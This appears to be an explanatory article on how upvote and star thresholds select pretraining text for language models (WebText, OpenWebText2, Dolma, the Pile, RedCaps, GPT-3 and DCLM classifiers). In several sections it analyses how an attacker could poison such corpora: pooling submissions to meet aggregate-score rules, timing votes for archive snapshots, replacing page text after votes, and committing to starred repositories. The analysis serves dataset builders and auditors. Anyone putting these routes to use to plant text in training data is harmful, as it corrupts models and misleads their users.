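# Social upvote thresholds as filters for language-model training data, and how cheaply they can be manipulated

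## Reddit votes and the WebText rule

Under a social upvote threshold, developers include a web page, post or comment in a language model's training data only if users of a social site gave it at least a set number of votes. The best-known example is WebText, the collection of web pages used to train GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. OpenAI built WebText from pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least 3. Developers like such rules because users have already judged the content for free. But almost anyone can open an account and vote, so an outsider can try to get a particular page into the collection by arranging votes for it.

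### Why the raw web needs filtering

Language models first learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text called a pretraining corpus. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn other tasks in the process. For example, their corpus, WebText, contains passages that quote some French and then give the English, and a model that learns to predict such passages gets some practice in translation. The team therefore wanted text from as many subjects and settings as possible, whereas most earlier work had trained on a single kind, such as news articles or fiction.

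Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped web pages, was many orders of magnitude larger than the datasets then in use, but much of its text was poor. Trinh and Le, who used it in a 2018 study of commonsense reasoning, reported that many of the documents were mostly unintelligible. Radford and colleagues, who developed GPT-2, cite that study and had similar problems in their own first experiments with Common Crawl.

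Trinh and Le got their best results by keeping only the documents that most resembled the test they wanted their model to pass. Radford and colleagues called this pragmatic but did not want to guess in advance what tasks their model would face. They wrote that paying people to read and sort a full crawl would be "exceptionally expensive". WebText ended up with about 8 million documents. Reading each for one minute would take some 133,000 hours, or about 67 years of full-time work, and people sorting a full crawl would also have to read the pages they rejected.

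The WebText team looked for pages that people had already sorted for their own reasons. The documentation of OpenWebText2, a later public corpus modeled on WebText, describes Reddit as offering "decentralized curation by design".

### How a Reddit post gets its score

Reddit users post submissions to subreddits, topic communities that each have their own moderators and voters. A link submission points to a page outside Reddit, while other submissions contain only text, an image or a title. The mix depends on each subreddit's rules. At the time of *Judging a book by its cover* (2021), a study of post titles, r/politics accepted only links, r/depression only text, and r/AskReddit only titles. A corpus built from outbound links in submissions will therefore draw heavily on some subreddits and get nothing from others, however busy they are.

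Anyone with an account can vote each submission up or down once. The score is upvotes minus downvotes, so a filter that uses only the score cannot distinguish a post with sharply divided votes from one with a little unopposed support. Mills, a Lancaster University researcher who studied Reddit's voting system for his thesis, points out that a post with 100 upvotes and 90 downvotes has the same standing as one with 10 upvotes and no downvotes.

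Scores also decide what people get to see. Within a subreddit, according to *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015), Reddit ordered links by a "hot score":

hot score = log(upvotes − downvotes) − age in minutes / 750

Mills explains that the logarithm has base 10, so a rise in score from 1 to 10 lifts a post as much as a rise from 10 to 100. A tenfold rise offsets 750 minutes (12.5 hours) of age, and a rise from 1 to 3 offsets about six hours. The first few votes therefore lift a post more than later ones do, and a post without them soon ranks below newer posts.

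Many Reddit posts get very few votes. Reddit's administrators gave Mills the site's voting records for March 2009, when users made 352,902 submissions and cast about 3.4 million votes. Of those submissions, 47.5% had just one vote, while 7.8% received 80% of all the votes. About 70% of posts in the catch-all subreddit reddit.com stayed at one vote, compared with about 14% in r/programming. Mills thinks it more likely that many of the neglected posts went unseen than that people saw them and chose not to vote. If he is right, a low score is weak evidence that a page is bad.

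Reddit automatically starts each new post at 1 by adding a vote on the author's behalf, so the single vote on those neglected posts did not come from a reader. Mills's figures are good evidence for this because they come from the server records, although they describe the site in 2009. A user named Russell C describes the same starting score in a forum post comparing Reddit with the question site Server Fault, but this is weak evidence.

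The word "karma" is confusing because people use it for two quantities. In the GPT-2 paper, as in *Judging a book by its cover*, it means the score of one post. On Reddit itself it usually means account karma, a running total for each user, which *Towards Understanding the Information Ecosystem Through the Lens of Multiple Web Communities* (2019) defines as roughly the sum of the scores of everything that user has posted. Moderators of some subreddits turn away accounts that are very new or have little account karma, but account karma adds nothing to a post's score, which starts at 1 regardless of who posts it.

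### Blurred numbers

Reddit has long altered some of the vote counts it displays, a practice it calls fuzzing. Reddit tries to detect and cancel votes cast by bots, and according to Mills, fuzzing makes it harder for a bot's owner to tell from the totals when this has happened. An owner who knew the bot had been caught could work out why and build a better one.

Sources disagree about whether the noise affects the score itself. Mills writes that only the separate totals of upvotes and downvotes were unreliable and that the difference between them was accurate. Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015), in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, report that Reddit said the same about the period in which they collected their data, September 2013 to January 2014. They add that Reddit replaced the two totals with a "semi-accurate points system" in July 2014. But Baumgartner, Zannettou and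 colleagues (2020), in *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset*, which describes a large archive of Reddit posts, warn users that Reddit "fuzzes the real score". The sources may disagree partly because they describe different periods.

In December 2016, Robertson (2016), in *Reddit upvotes and downvotes are about to be less fictional*, reported another change: Reddit was dropping old rules that had masked scores and recalculating the scores of older posts, many of which would rise. In *sticky comment experiment results worldnews.01.31.2017* (2017), researchers who were sampling scores in r/worldnews every four minutes describe catching the switch on December 6 and write that Reddit had until then held scores under a ceiling. A ceiling on the most popular posts hardly matters for a threshold as low as 3, but blurring scores by a single point does, because it can move a post across the threshold in either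 direction.

### The rule and what it left out

For the GPT-2 paper, Radford and colleagues built WebText by scraping all outbound links from Reddit that had received at least 3 karma. They treated the score as a heuristic for whether other users had found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny". This standard doesn't measure accuracy, so a false story that amused people would meet it as well as a careful explanation would.

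The rule produced 45 million links. The team extracted the text from these pages with two tools, Dragnet and Newspaper, which separate an article from the surrounding page code. For the version used in the paper, they left out links created after December 2017, removed duplicates and did some further cleaning by rules of thumb. They also removed every Wikipedia page, because many other datasets draw on Wikipedia and GPT-2 might otherwise have been trained on text used to test it. This left slightly more than 8 million documents totaling 40 GB, or about 5,000 bytes per document. Fewer than one in five of the original links became documents, and the paper does not break down the losses by cause.

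The largest GPT-2 model beat the best published results on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without any training on them. That success made the Reddit rule well known, but Radford and colleagues did not publish a comparison of different thresholds, or of WebText with an equal amount of unfiltered text, so their results don't show how much the votes contributed.

Anyone trying to repeat the procedure would soon find gaps, including when OpenAI read the scores (the snapshot). Scores change as people vote, so Baumgartner and colleagues store the retrieval time with each archived submission. A post with a score of 3 one evening may be back at 1 the next day, and a dataset builder who reads the score then will reject a page that an earlier reading would have accepted.

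Users often post the same address in several subreddits, and Radford and colleagues also do not explain whether one of those posts had to reach 3 alone or whether the scores could be added together. If three people each submit a page and nobody else votes on it, each post stays at 1. The aggregate score, the sum over all submissions of that address, is 3, so the page would pass under the second method without a vote from any reader.

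The phrase "outbound links from Reddit" is ambiguous, since people post links in comments as well as in submissions. The OpenWebText2 documentation takes it to mean links in submissions with a score of 3 or higher, which is the natural reading. OpenAI released neither WebText nor the code that produced it, so outsiders have had to interpret such details themselves.

### Two more votes

On the natural reading, the automatic first vote changes what the number 3 means. Let u be the upvotes and d the downvotes that other people give a post. Its score is then

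score = 1 + u − d

and it reaches 3 when u − d is at least 2. Two upvotes from other people are enough if nobody objects, and each downvote has to be offset by one more upvote. For a threshold of any size T, the net number of votes needed from others is T − 1. The same arithmetic works against a page. One downvote is enough to push out a page that stands at exactly 3, provided that no other submission of it qualifies.

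The threshold of 3 is close to the median score of a Reddit post. Glenski and colleagues recorded the scores of posts four days after submission and found a median of 2, so at least half of the posts scored below 3. Their sample covers all kinds of posts, not just links, and predates the December 2016 change. Still, it suggests that the rule mainly screened out posts that almost nobody had voted for, rather than selecting only popular ones.

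Anyone who builds or judges such a filter needs to know what they can conclude about a page that passed, and how much it would cost someone to get a page through that would otherwise fail. The answers are connected because the score doesn't show who cast the votes. A score of 3 may mean that at least two strangers came across a link and liked it, which is some evidence of human interest, but it may also mean that the author has two friends or two spare accounts.

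The attacker here is someone who wants chosen pages to enter a future pretraining corpus. He might want to spread a political claim, get a product mentioned favourably, or plant text that makes a model misbehave. He has no access to the builder's computers and relies on publishing a page, submitting a link to it and arranging votes, all of which any member of the public can do. Vote manipulation means any voting arranged to change a score, whether through bots, paid voters or one person using several accounts. To succeed, the attacker needs enough of those votes to survive Reddit's checks until the snapshot, whose date he probably does not know, and he has to keep the page online until the builder downloads it.

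Someone who only wants a page to reach WebText's threshold of 3 karma does not need an audience. They can post it in a quiet subreddit, where few real users are likely to see it and vote it down. The advertisers and pranksters who usually manipulate Reddit have a harder task, because they want real people to see what they post. Even so, journalists Phil Harper and Jay McGregor got two made-up stories onto the front page for under $200, according to SiliconANGLE's *Move over, Facebook* (2016).

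## Turning votes into a list of pages

OpenAI never released WebText or its code, so studying how votes become a training corpus means looking at public imitations. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen made the first, OpenWebText, in 2019. EleutherAI, a research group that trains open language models, then made a larger one, OpenWebText2, and published its code. Both projects collected Reddit submissions with their scores, extracted the links, applied the threshold, downloaded the pages, pulled out the text and removed duplicates. Applying the threshold is the simplest step, but choices made in the others change which pages pass it.

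### Collecting submissions and addresses

Baumgartner and colleagues reported in 2020 that Reddit's API, the interface through which programs request its data, returned at most 100 items per request. Their archive, Pushshift, held 651,778,198 submissions from June 2005 to April 2019, so collecting them from Reddit would have taken at least 6.5 million requests. Pushshift offered them as monthly files with one line per submission. Each line gives the address the submission links to, the subreddit, the author's account name, the score, when it was posted and when Pushshift retrieved it.

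The instructions in EleutherAI's *Dataset Replication* begin with downloading these files and loading the addresses into a database. The files were usually a few months out of date, which EleutherAI accepted because it didn't need recent pages.

Archives of this kind are incomplete. A Reddit user compiled an earlier one through the API. About 350,000 of its 1.65 billion comments were missing because requests had failed, according to *Averaging Gone Wrong* (2016), a study of how people's behavior on Reddit changes over time. That is a tiny share, but when a submission is missing, its votes are missing too, and if no other post links to the same page, the page never reaches the list.

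Next, the builder has to discard links that lead to no usable text. Text posts are easy to drop from Pushshift's files because each one is flagged as a text post and its link field contains its own Reddit address. Gokaslan and Cohen also excluded anything that was not an ordinary web page. EleutherAI filtered lightly at the download stage, mainly to avoid spending time on files that obviously held no text.

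Both teams then merged duplicate addresses, but neither team's description defines when two addresses count as the same. One article can have several addresses, because people may link to it with "http" or "https", or with a tracking code after a question mark. A builder who treats these as different pages splits the article's votes, so two submissions with a score of 2 each are never added up to 4.

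Merging too many addresses causes a different error. Some sites identify each article by the part of the address after the question mark, so "?id=412" and "?id=413" are unrelated stories. A builder who cuts off everything after the question mark merges all of these articles into one address, and an article that nobody liked is credited with the votes of a popular one. Stripping only known tracking codes is safer.

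### Did OpenWebText use the threshold?

It is unclear whether OpenWebText applied the 3-karma rule. Its builders write that they started by "extracting all Reddit post urls" from a dataset of submissions, in a description reproduced in UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Open Web Text Corpus* (2019). They then describe removing duplicate links, non-English pages, near-copies and short texts, but they don't mention a minimum score.

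EleutherAI's *WebText Background* lists only the removal of near-copies and short texts as steps Gokaslan and Cohen took to make OpenWebText. It also calls OpenWebText an open source reproduction of WebText, which could imply that they copied WebText's rule, but it reports that their original code is unavailable.

The size of the corpus is weak evidence for a threshold. OpenWebText has 8,013,769 documents, about 12% as many as the 69.5 million in the unfiltered release of OpenWebText2. OpenWebText stops at December 2017, more than two years earlier, and leaves out non-English pages, near-copies and short pages. Those differences would have to account for a gap of nearly nine pages in ten, which would be easier to explain if the builders had also applied a score filter they didn't mention. But they may instead have stopped downloading once they had enough text, since they shuffled their links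 first and their corpus comes to 40 GB (38 GB in binary units), the same size as WebText.

Anyone who has the addresses behind OpenWebText could test this by looking up their scores in an archive. If many of the pages never scored above 1, there was no threshold. Until someone does this, the rule remains unconfirmed for this corpus. The same doubt applies to research that uses OpenWebText as a stand-in for WebText, including a later audit of its toxic language.

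### Adding scores together

EleutherAI did apply a threshold of 3, but to the aggregate score of an address rather than to any single post. Suppose people submit an address n times, and the submissions have scores s₁ to sₙ. A per-submission rule keeps the page if the highest of these scores is at least 3. The aggregate rule keeps it if

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ ≥ 3

Each submission starts at 1 because of the automatic vote. If a page has n submissions, which together receive U more upvotes and D downvotes, its total is n + U − D. To reach 3, the page needs a net 3 − n votes from other people. That is two votes with one submission, one with two, and none with three.

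| Scores of the submissions | Highest score | Sum | Per-submission rule | Aggregate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | keep | keep |
| 2 and 1 | 2 | 3 | reject | keep |
| 1, 1 and 1 | 1 | 3 | reject | keep |
| 5 and −4 | 5 | 1 | keep | reject |

The page with scores of 5 and −4 fails because its net five downvotes in one community outweigh its net four upvotes in the other.

EleutherAI acknowledges that adding scores makes the threshold "slightly lower in some cases" and expects negative scores on other submissions to balance this out. But "slightly" is an understatement for a page with three submissions, which faces no threshold at all. The balancing also happens only across the corpus as a whole, because downvotes on one page do not keep out another. It also requires the archive to have recorded negative scores. If scores stopped at zero, the last example in the table could not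 occur, and extra submissions could never lower a page's total.

One person can make all three submissions by posting the same link in three subreddits and leaving each post at a score of 1. Under the aggregate rule, an opponent can also lower a page's total by submitting the page to a community that is sure to vote it down.

Users of OpenWebText2 can undo this choice, because EleutherAI stored the individual scores with each document, along with the subreddits, titles, posting times and submission IDs. They can drop every page whose highest score is below 3. The stored fields don't include the submitters' account names, so checking whether one person made all three posts means looking up the IDs in a Reddit archive.

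### Downloading the pages

A builder can apply the threshold before or after downloading the pages. Filtering first saves a lot of work, but downloading everything first lets the builder try another threshold later without going back for pages that may have disappeared.

EleutherAI's download took several weeks of computing time. By default, its program ran 60 processes at once and stopped trying to load a page after 30 seconds, so it could miss pages on slow or unreliable sites even if they had enough upvotes.

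People vote on a URL, but the text at that URL can change. OpenWebText2 covers submissions from 2005 to April 2020, so a page posted in 2005 could have gone through some 15 years of edits before EleutherAI fetched it. Most changes are innocent, such as a correction or a new owner for an old domain. But an attacker could collect votes for a harmless article and then replace the text. The score would still count, because the dataset's builder has no record of what the voters saw.

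Both teams extracted the text with Newspaper, one of the two tools OpenAI had used for WebText. Gokaslan and Cohen then used fastText, a language tool from Facebook, to find and remove pages that were not in English. According to EleutherAI, OpenAI had removed such pages too. EleutherAI kept pages in every language and recorded which language Newspaper had detected, so that users could filter by language themselves. A Portuguese article with thousands of upvotes could therefore appear in OpenWebText2 but not in OpenWebText.

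### Removing copies and short texts

The same text often appears at many addresses, as when dozens of newspapers print one news agency's story. To find such copies, both teams broke each document into 5-grams, which are runs of five consecutive items, usually words. The similarity of two documents A and B is the number of 5-grams they share, divided by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

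Gokaslan and Cohen removed documents with a similarity above 0.5. Two documents with 1,000 distinct 5-grams each reach that level when they share about 667, or two-thirds. Getting a press release below that threshold takes a thorough rewrite rather than light editing.

Comparing every pair of documents would take far too long, since even the 8 million documents that remained in OpenWebText form about 32 trillion pairs. Both teams therefore used MinHash, which estimates the similarity of two documents without comparing their texts. A hash function turns each 5-gram into a scrambled but repeatable number, and the program stores only the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their similarity, so the program can estimate it by repeating this with several hash functions and counting the matches. Locality-sensitive hashing then groups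 documents with matching numbers so that the program can ignore most pairs.

EleutherAI used 10 hash functions, so its similarity estimates are rough. For two documents with a true similarity of 0.5, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or about 0.16. Deduplication will therefore keep both documents in some pairs well above the similarity threshold and remove one document from some pairs below it.

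EleutherAI's procedure removes duplicate texts after applying the threshold, so copies of a text can't pool their votes. Suppose ten newspapers print the same story and each version has an aggregate score of 2. All ten fail, although their combined score is 20. Removing copies also means that an attacker gains little by publishing one text at a hundred addresses unless he rewrites it each time.

As a last step, Gokaslan and Cohen dropped every document with fewer than 128 tokens, or roughly 100 English words. A rule like this removes error messages and cookie notices downloaded by mistake, but also short poems, jokes and picture captions, some of which people had probably voted for. EleutherAI's instructions don't include a minimum length, but each document comes with a word count, so users can set one.

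### How much gets through

EleutherAI released OpenWebText2 in two versions. The raw version, with only duplicate URLs removed, has 69,547,149 documents and 193.89 GB of text. The filtered version has 17,103,059 documents and 65.86 GB, or about 25% of the documents and 34% of the text, so its average document is longer, at about 3,850 bytes compared with 2,790. Longer pages may attract more votes, or short pages may more often be copies of each other, but we can't tell which from these totals.

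More than a quarter of the pages met the threshold, but the filtered version is only about a quarter the size of the raw one because near-copies were also removed. The builders put the rate of duplicates at 28%. If that rate applies to the pages that had already passed the score filter, about 23.8 million pages, or 34% of the raw version, had an aggregate score of at least 3. This is in line with the median score of 2 that Glenski and colleagues found for Reddit posts in general.

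These figures also help resolve a contradiction about the order of the steps. *Dataset Replication* describes EleutherAI downloading the pages first and then filtering them by score, while another account of the same corpus puts the filter before the download. The released files fit the first account better. If EleutherAI had filtered first, the raw version would contain only pages that met the threshold, and removing 28% of them as duplicates would leave about 50 million documents rather than 17 million.

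The published code may explain the confusion. The program that produces the list of addresses has its own setting for the minimum aggregate score, which defaults to 3. Anyone who runs it unchanged will filter before downloading, and can't lower the threshold later without a new download.

### When the archive read the score

A builder who uses an archive gets the score as it stood when the archive retrieved the post. The timing of retrieval matters most in the first days after posting. According to *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, posts receive very little activity after that, and their state after 48 hours is close to their state months later. A score from the first hour may be a poor guide to how readers will respond.

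Baumgartner and colleagues don't report how long after a post went up Pushshift usually read its score. *reddit deletions*, an online analysis of posts that later vanished, estimates that Pushshift took in posts "typically within a day". *What Makes Programmers Laugh?* (2024), a study of r/ProgrammerHumor, reports that Pushshift saved submissions very quickly and seldom updated them. It treats those scores as unreliable for that reason and uses new ones fetched from Reddit.

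Pushshift began collecting in 2015 and added the site's earlier history afterwards. The 114 million submissions from October 2007 to December 2014 that *Averaging Gone Wrong* describes also came from the API, many of them collected long after people had stopped voting. A corpus that spans both periods may therefore apply one threshold to two kinds of score. The score of a link from 2012 includes all its votes, while a link from 2018 that was archived in its first minutes may still be recorded at 1, even if it reached 500 that evening.

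It is unclear how much this affected OpenWebText2, because the remarks about speed concern Pushshift's live collection and the monthly files may contain later readings. The number of pages that passed suggests that many scores had time to grow before they were read. If Pushshift had read every post at the moment of posting, only addresses with at least three submissions could have reached 3. A builder can calculate the delay for each submission by subtracting the posting time from the retrieval time.

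For an attacker, an early snapshot is convenient. Say he arranges m votes for a post, and a fraction σ of them still count when the archive reads the score. This fraction is the survival share. With u upvotes and d downvotes from everyone else, the archive records

score = 1 + u − d + σm

Suppose he buys four votes, nobody else votes, and Reddit cancels three of the four on the second day. After 12 hours the survival share is 1 and the score is 5. After three days the survival share is 0.25 and the score is 2. But an archive that recorded the post after 12 hours still lists a score of 5, so a builder who relies on that archive years later will accept the page.

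This also makes the attacker's timing easier. He doesn't know when someone will build a corpus, but if he knows that the archive collects new posts within a day, he knows when his votes need to be in place. He can even delete the post afterwards. *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion*, an essay on the archive and privacy, describes Pushshift as having struggled to keep up with deletion requests.

Checking whether submissions have since disappeared would be a poor test for manipulation, because ordinary users delete a great deal. *reddit deletions* found that 51% of submissions in one sample from r/relationship_advice were gone. Checking the scores again after a delay is more useful, but requires access to Reddit.

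### Who can still get the data

Outsiders had that access when EleutherAI built OpenWebText2, but Reddit has withdrawn it in stages. In 2023 it tightened its API terms and cut off Pushshift. According to *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion*, one purported reason was that Pushshift kept posts that users had deleted. The archive still exists, but Reddit moderators must now log in and get a token that expires after 24 hours before they can search it, according to Pushshift's *NCRI Reddit Access*.

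Companies can instead pay Reddit for its data. Reddit agreed in 2024 to license its content to Google for training AI models, according to Realtid's *Reddit har varit kung på internet i årtionden* (2026). MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026) reports that Reddit will keep its existing data agreements while it closes the public routes.

The number of public routes has since fallen. *Reddit to Remove RSS* (Tsai, 2026) links to Tsai's earlier posts about two restrictions. In August 2025, Reddit decided to block the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages, and in 2026 it introduced a login requirement for Old Reddit, the site's older and simpler design. An auditor could have used the dated copies to compare the score on a Reddit page at two different times.

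In September 2026 Reddit announced that it would also end its RSS feeds, which let people and programs follow new posts without visiting the site. According to *Reddit is killing RSS feeds on 13 November, blaming AI scraping* (Constantin, 2026), Reddit would stop accepting new requests for API access on October 31 and end RSS on November 13. It would begin to cut off unregistered apps on January 12, 2027, and end public API access in March 2027. Registered apps can move to Reddit's Developer Platform, and more than 14,000 apps and bots had signed up to do so.

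Reddit appears to have shut down its RSS feeds on schedule. Downes (2026) wrote in *Reddit Blamed Scrapers for Killing RSS* on November 13 that Reddit was shutting them down that day. He doubted that scrapers were the real reason and pointed to advertising, because logged-in users already bring in more than 80% of Reddit's revenue and Reddit can show them better-targeted ads.

The company's accounts make this plausible. Advertising brought in $847 million of its $895 million in third-quarter revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *Reddit's Estimated Visits Fell 13% in October* (2026). But the two motives are compatible, since Reddit's chief executive also argued that logged-in users are harder to scrape.

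Marketplace's *Reddit pivots to a login-only experience* (2026) reports that Reddit will soon require users to log in even to read much of its content. The company planned to begin with tests in selected markets outside the United States in the last quarter of 2026.

Outsiders can still rebuild a list from older posts because other people have copies of the data. On the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, open-index hosts a public archive of Reddit submissions and comments, including scores, from 2005 to February 2026. But such copies can disappear. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for the_pile_openwebtext2* now describes that site's copy of OpenWebText2 as defunct because the source data are no longer available.

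Outsiders will soon have no public API for collecting the scores of newer posts, or for reading them again later as the r/ProgrammerHumor researchers did. A company with a license may still be able to build a list of pages from Reddit votes, but others will find it hard to check which posts put a page on the list or whether those posts kept their votes. These changes hinder attackers much less, because they need only accounts that can post and vote.

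## Using votes on comments, answers and code, and training classifiers on upvoted text

WebText's builders applied a vote threshold to links, but the method works for anything people vote on. Developers have also used it on Reddit comments, answers on question sites, computer code and captioned photographs. They used the votes directly, including a text in the corpus if enough people had voted for it or for the post or project it belonged to.

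Votes can also select text indirectly. A developer can train a quality classifier, a small model, to distinguish upvoted texts from ordinary web text, then run it over a large crawl and keep the pages it scores highest, whether or not anyone voted for them. This can yield far more text. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the 2020 successor to GPT-2, on a dataset with 19 billion tokens from an enlarged WebText and 410 billion from crawled pages chosen with the help of such a classifier.

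### Comments on Reddit

Dolma is an English corpus of three trillion tokens that the Allen Institute for AI built to train its OLMo models. About 3% of it consists of 377 million Reddit posts and comments, taken from Pushshift's files for 2005 to March 2023. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) describe dropping every comment with a score below 3. Comments, like posts, start at 1, so to be kept a comment needs at least two more upvotes than downvotes from other people.

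Soldaini and colleagues give two reasons for this rule, both from earlier studies of Reddit rather than their own experiment. Low scores are more common among comments deep inside a conversation, and among content likely to set off emotional arguments. The first reason has little to do with how good a comment is, but it makes sense for Dolma because the corpus treats each comment as a separate document, and a deeply nested reply is often hard to follow alone. They also cite WebText and OpenWebText as precedents, although it is unclear whether OpenWebText used a threshold.

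They made each post and comment a separate document because that format gave the best results in a test. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on three versions of the Reddit data: single posts and comments, comments joined into dialogues, and whole threads. They suspect that the formatting needed to join comments hurt the results of the other two versions.

The vote rule applies only to comments. A text submission needs no votes at all, provided that it gets through the other filters, which remove:

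- texts that are too short, or longer than 40,000 characters
- texts that their authors deleted, moderators removed or authors labeled as "over 18"
- everything from 26,123 subreddits that Reddit had banned or that carried a lot of sexual or otherwise adult content, including any where more than 10% of posts had an adult tag
- texts that are not in English, or that a classifier rates as hateful or obscene

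The paper gives conflicting minimum lengths for submissions. The main text sets the minimum at 500 characters for comments and 400 for submissions, which got a lower limit because they looked better on inspection. The data sheet at the end gives 500 for both. Anyone who needs the exact rule can check the published code.

The exemption for submissions is more useful to an attacker than the low threshold for comments. A submission of about 90 words in a subreddit that isn't on the list needs no votes to pass the filter.

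### Answers and code

*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes a 22-part corpus that EleutherAI assembled, using votes in OpenWebText2 and two other parts. From Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, they took up to three answers per question, each with at least three upvotes. This gave 15.6 million documents from 365 sites, and most of the documents came from the programming site Stack Overflow.

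Here an answer has to meet a minimum score and also rank among the top three. The ranking has no effect on a question with two answers, but on a question with 30, an attacker's answer has to beat 27 others, and three votes may not be enough. He would do better to choose questions with few answers. Gao and colleagues included the questions along with the answers, but don't mention a minimum score for questions.

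For code, Gao and colleagues used GitHub, where programmers publish projects called repositories and users can give them stars. Explicitly following WebText, they treated stars as a sign of quality and kept repositories with more than 100 stars. They then extracted the text files, skipping those larger than 100 kB because most of them were repetitive data or machine-generated code.

A star applies to a whole repository, so the threshold lets in files that nobody who starred the repository ever opened. Someone who wants to plant a text can therefore get a small change accepted into a repository that already has enough stars, rather than collect new ones. Even then, the text might not be used. Gao and colleagues collected 631 GiB of text using the star threshold but kept a random 95 GiB, so a file that met every condition had about a 15% chance of ending up in the Pile.

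Dolma's code may also have been filtered by stars. Soldaini and colleagues write that they used rules from StarCoder, an earlier code model, which remove repositories with few or no stars. They don't give a threshold, and stars aren't in the data sheet's list of filters. Adding the StarCoder rules improved their test models, but those rules also remove files with too few or too many comments, so the result doesn't show whether filtering by stars helped.

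Developers who take text from a voting site don't always use the votes. The Pile also includes discussions from Hacker News, a site where users vote on links much as they do on Reddit. Gao and colleagues kept every story that had at least one comment and that moderators had not flagged. When a comment had several replies, they followed the one with the most replies of its own.

### Photographs with captions

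*RedCaps* (Desai, Kaul and colleagues, 2021), a dataset for training models that connect pictures with language, contains 12 million images from Reddit, each captioned with the title of its post. It excludes posts with fewer than 2 upvotes. If that count includes the automatic vote each post starts with, one vote from another person was enough to meet the threshold.

This is the lowest threshold described here, but Desai and colleagues relied more on their choice of subreddits and used votes only to remove images that nobody liked. They picked 350 subreddits by hand, favoring communities that share photographs and describe them plainly in the title, such as r/birdsofprey and r/macarons. They avoided subreddits where people post jokes, political commentary or pictures of themselves.

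They also collected each post at least six months after it was made, so that its vote count could settle. An attacker's votes would have to stay in place for that long.

| Corpus | What people voted on | Minimum | What the votes admit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | Reddit comment | Score of 3 | The comment |
| Dolma | Reddit text submission | None | No votes needed |
| The Pile | Stack Exchange answer | 3 upvotes, and in the top three | The answer |
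| The Pile | GitHub repository | 101 stars | Text files in the repository |
| RedCaps | Reddit image post | 2 upvotes | The image and the post's title |

Vote scores and star counts aren't comparable across sites. On a site where scores start at 0, a score of 3 takes one more voter than on Reddit, where they start at 1. Users can star a repository but can't downvote it, so its opponents can't lower its total as they can with a Reddit post.

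### How GPT-3's builders taught a classifier with WebText

OpenAI returned to Common Crawl for GPT-3 because WebText was too small. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports that lightly filtered crawl text was still of lower quality than curated collections. OpenAI therefore made the crawl more like the collections it trusted.

The classifier's positive examples came from WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books from the web. Its negative examples were unfiltered pages from Common Crawl. Nobody checked whether each negative example was bad, so they included some good pages.

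Next, they split each document into words and counted them. A hash function assigned each word to one of a limited number of slots, which kept the list of counts to a fixed length but made some words share a slot. This method ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" produce the same counts.

They then trained a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each slot. For a new document with counts x₁ to xₙ, it calculates

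s = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

where w₁ to wₙ are the weights and b is a constant. The result s lies between 0 and 1, and it is high when a document uses words that were more typical of the positive examples. It has nothing to do with a Reddit score.

Finally, they decided which pages to keep. Instead of setting a fixed cutoff, they drew a random number for each page from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small values and a few large ones. They kept the page if

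random number > 1 − s

With the software they used, the chance that the random number exceeds a value t is (1 + t)^−α, where α controls how strict the filter is. Substituting 1 − s for t gives the chance of keeping a page:

P(keep) = (2 − s)^−α

Brown and colleagues set α to 9 to match the spread of ratings that the classifier gave to WebText. EleutherAI used the same procedure for Pile-CC, the part of the Pile taken from Common Crawl, but set α to 3.

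| Classifier's rating s | Chance of keeping, α = 9 (GPT-3) | Chance of keeping, α = 3 (Pile-CC) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 12.5% |

Brown and colleagues used the random draw to keep mostly pages with high ratings, but also some that were unlike their positive examples. Filtering and removing near-copies shrank the crawl from 45 TB of compressed text to 570 GB. They also removed copies of WebText pages, so the remaining pages were largely ones that the original Reddit filter had not selected.

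Brown and colleagues say the filter improved results on a range of text samples from outside the training data, but they give no figures. They also don't separate the contribution of WebText from that of Wikipedia and the books. In their acknowledgements, they thank the people who upvoted WebText's content.

EleutherAI's version depended more heavily on votes. Gao and colleagues tried using the whole Pile as the positive examples but settled on OpenWebText2 alone, so votes on the pages behind 63 GiB of text helped select another 227 GiB. With α at 3, though, the selection was mild. The filter kept 23.9% of pages overall, and a page with the lowest possible rating still had a 12.5% chance of being kept, more than half the average. GPT-3's setting of 9 would have kept 6% of pages.

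### The DCLM classifier

*DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024) describes a data-filtering competition. Its organizers collected 240 trillion tokens of text from Common Crawl and fixed the model and training method, so that any difference in the results would come from the choice of data. They also entered their own dataset, DCLM-Baseline, built with a classifier that learned partly from Reddit votes.

The team trained the classifier with fastText, the tool that OpenWebText's builders used to detect English, on 200,000 positive and 200,000 negative examples. The negatives were random web pages that had already been filtered for spam and duplicates with simple rules. Of the positives, 100,000 came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with responses, which leaves about 100,000 from r/ExplainLikeImFive (ELI5), a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations.

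Each ELI5 example consists of a question and its highest-scoring answer. If answers tied, the team took the longest. They used a thread only if

- the question had a score of at least 0
- the best answer had a score of at least 5
- there were at least three comments

The first condition filters out very little, since a question fails only if downvotes outnumber other people's upvotes by two. The second requires a net four votes from others. Becoming the top answer is the hardest part in a busy thread, and could take hundreds of votes.

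The classifier rates each page by its words and pairs of neighboring words, and the team kept the highest-rated 10%. Unlike the rule for GPT-3, this is a hard cutoff, so a page just below it is always excluded.

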